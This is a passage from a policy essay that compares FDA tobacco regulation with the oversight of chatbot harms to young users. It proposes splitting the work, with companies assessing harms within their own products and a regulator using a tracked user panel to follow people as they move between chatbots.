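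A bigger problem is that chatbots have no equivalent of the 42 substances. A chatbot's harm depends on who is using it, what they write and what they have told it before. Researchers can count bad replies, but they can't yet say how many lead to one injury. Starting to use a chatbot also isn't harmful in itself, as starting to use tobacco is. A child who starts using a chatbot with good safeguards may get help with maths or, in a crisis, a number to call. An AI regulator would therefore have to count some new users as a benefit and others as a harm.

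The tobacco process is also too slow for chatbots. ChatGPT offered GPT-4o for less than two years, so a review as long as ZYN's would have ended after ChatGPT had stopped offering the model. The FDA had received applications for nearly 27 million tobacco products by January 2025, and a regulator that licensed every version of every chatbot could also receive a huge number. These problems count against Bernstein's proposal for approval before launch, at least as a general rule. Regular assessment after launch, with the power to recall products, seems more practical.

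The ZYN decision also depended on a national survey that the FDA could consult regardless of what the company told it. No similar survey appears to track which chatbots teenagers use from year to year and which they have stopped using.

### A possible division of work

A practical system could have companies assess harms within their own products, where they can see what happens, and have a regulator assess harms that arise when people move between products, since it can follow them.

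Each company would test its full range of products. For a large developer, that means text and voice, paid and free versions, companion characters, and the main products that other firms build on its models. Companies would introduce each major safeguard to a random group of users first and report the results. After a closure or other major restriction, they would report how many people left, roughly how old they were, how much they had used the service and how many had exported their conversations. Bernstein also wants companies to report changes in how people use their products, and asks whether organisations such as schools should report on the AI tutors they provide.

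These reports could include a rating on the four risk factors that Do and colleagues used to assess changes to companion services. When two raters scored the same changes separately, their agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A regulator could therefore check a company's ratings and expect to reach similar ones. It would need to check them because companies have an obvious reason to rate their own changes as harmless.

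The regulator would run a panel of several thousand people, including teenagers whose parents had agreed, with tracking software on their phones and computers. Every few months, it would identify the products gaining the most users who had left other products, and test them with the same simulated crises. Some simulated users should confide in the product from the first message, since real people who switch may do so.

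When a new rule took effect, researchers would compare panel members it affected with similar people it did not, and estimate how much use moved to each alternative. They would then use the test results to estimate roughly how dangerous the added hours on those products were.

The panel would have to be large. Suppose 5% of 10,000 members used a service that then closed, and about half of those 500 people moved to a rival. Researchers could estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points. With only the 24 or so children in the Australian survey who really lost access, the margin would be about 20 points. Estimates based on hours of use would be less precise, because a few heavy users account for much of the time. The panel would also miss some of the teenagers who matter most, because those who hide a companion from their parents are unlikely to ask them for consent to install tracking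 software.

New York may offer an early chance to try this. A law signed on 28 October 2026 bars companies from offering twelve categories of chatbot features to minors, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Researchers could compare teenagers there with teenagers in states that have no such law, if they recruited both groups before companies changed their products. The law restricts features rather than closing services, so the comparison could show how many people leave because of a safeguard, a number missing from Bernstein's argument. But if companies made the same changes across the country, researchers would have no unaffected group to compare.

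Some public bodies already do parts of this work. Australia's regulator combines surveys, phone tracking and questions that companies must answer, though its study centres on social media. Liao and colleagues note that the European Commission's research centre began studying young people's use of chatbots in July 2026.

### What each kind of portfolio would catch

In this system, companies would assess their own portfolios and the regulator would assess a market portfolio. Each type of assessment would catch some moves between products that the other missed.

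| Move or product | Company portfolio | Market portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stops typing to a chatbot and starts speaking to it | Yes | Only if testers try both |
| ByteDance directs Doubao users to Maoxiang, which it also owns | Yes | Yes, if enough panel members move |
| A teenager leaves ChatGPT for Replika | Only the departure | Yes |
| A toymaker builds a bear on OpenAI's model | Only if it includes other firms' products | Only if it includes toys |
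| Someone rebuilds a companion on a home computer | Only the departure | Perhaps the move, but not how safe the copy is |
| Someone gives up AI | Only the departure | Only if the panel records other activities |

Assessing a company's portfolio allows a closer look than any regulator's panel would, because a company such as ByteDance holds its users' conversations on every product it owns. But for a developer with a single companion app, assessing the portfolio is the same as evaluating one product, and many of the riskiest services come from such developers.

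A company could also hide a dangerous product by reporting only the average incident rate across its products. Suppose people use its main chatbot for a million hours, with 1 incident per 1,000 hours, and its companion app for 10,000 hours, with 20 incidents per 1,000 hours. The combined rate is about 1.2 incidents per 1,000 hours, only slightly higher than the main chatbot's. Companies should therefore report the rate for each product as well as the combined rate.

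The difficulty with a market portfolio is deciding which products to include. If the regulator includes only products marketed as companions, it will miss the general-purpose chatbots, games and toys that people use in the same way. Tobacco regulators face a similar choice. FDA (2025) proposed a nicotine limit for cigarettes and certain other products that people burn, so that smokers who disliked weaker cigarettes would have fewer strong alternatives. An AI regulator could use the panel to decide, including any product that a meaningful number of people turned to when they left a chatbot.
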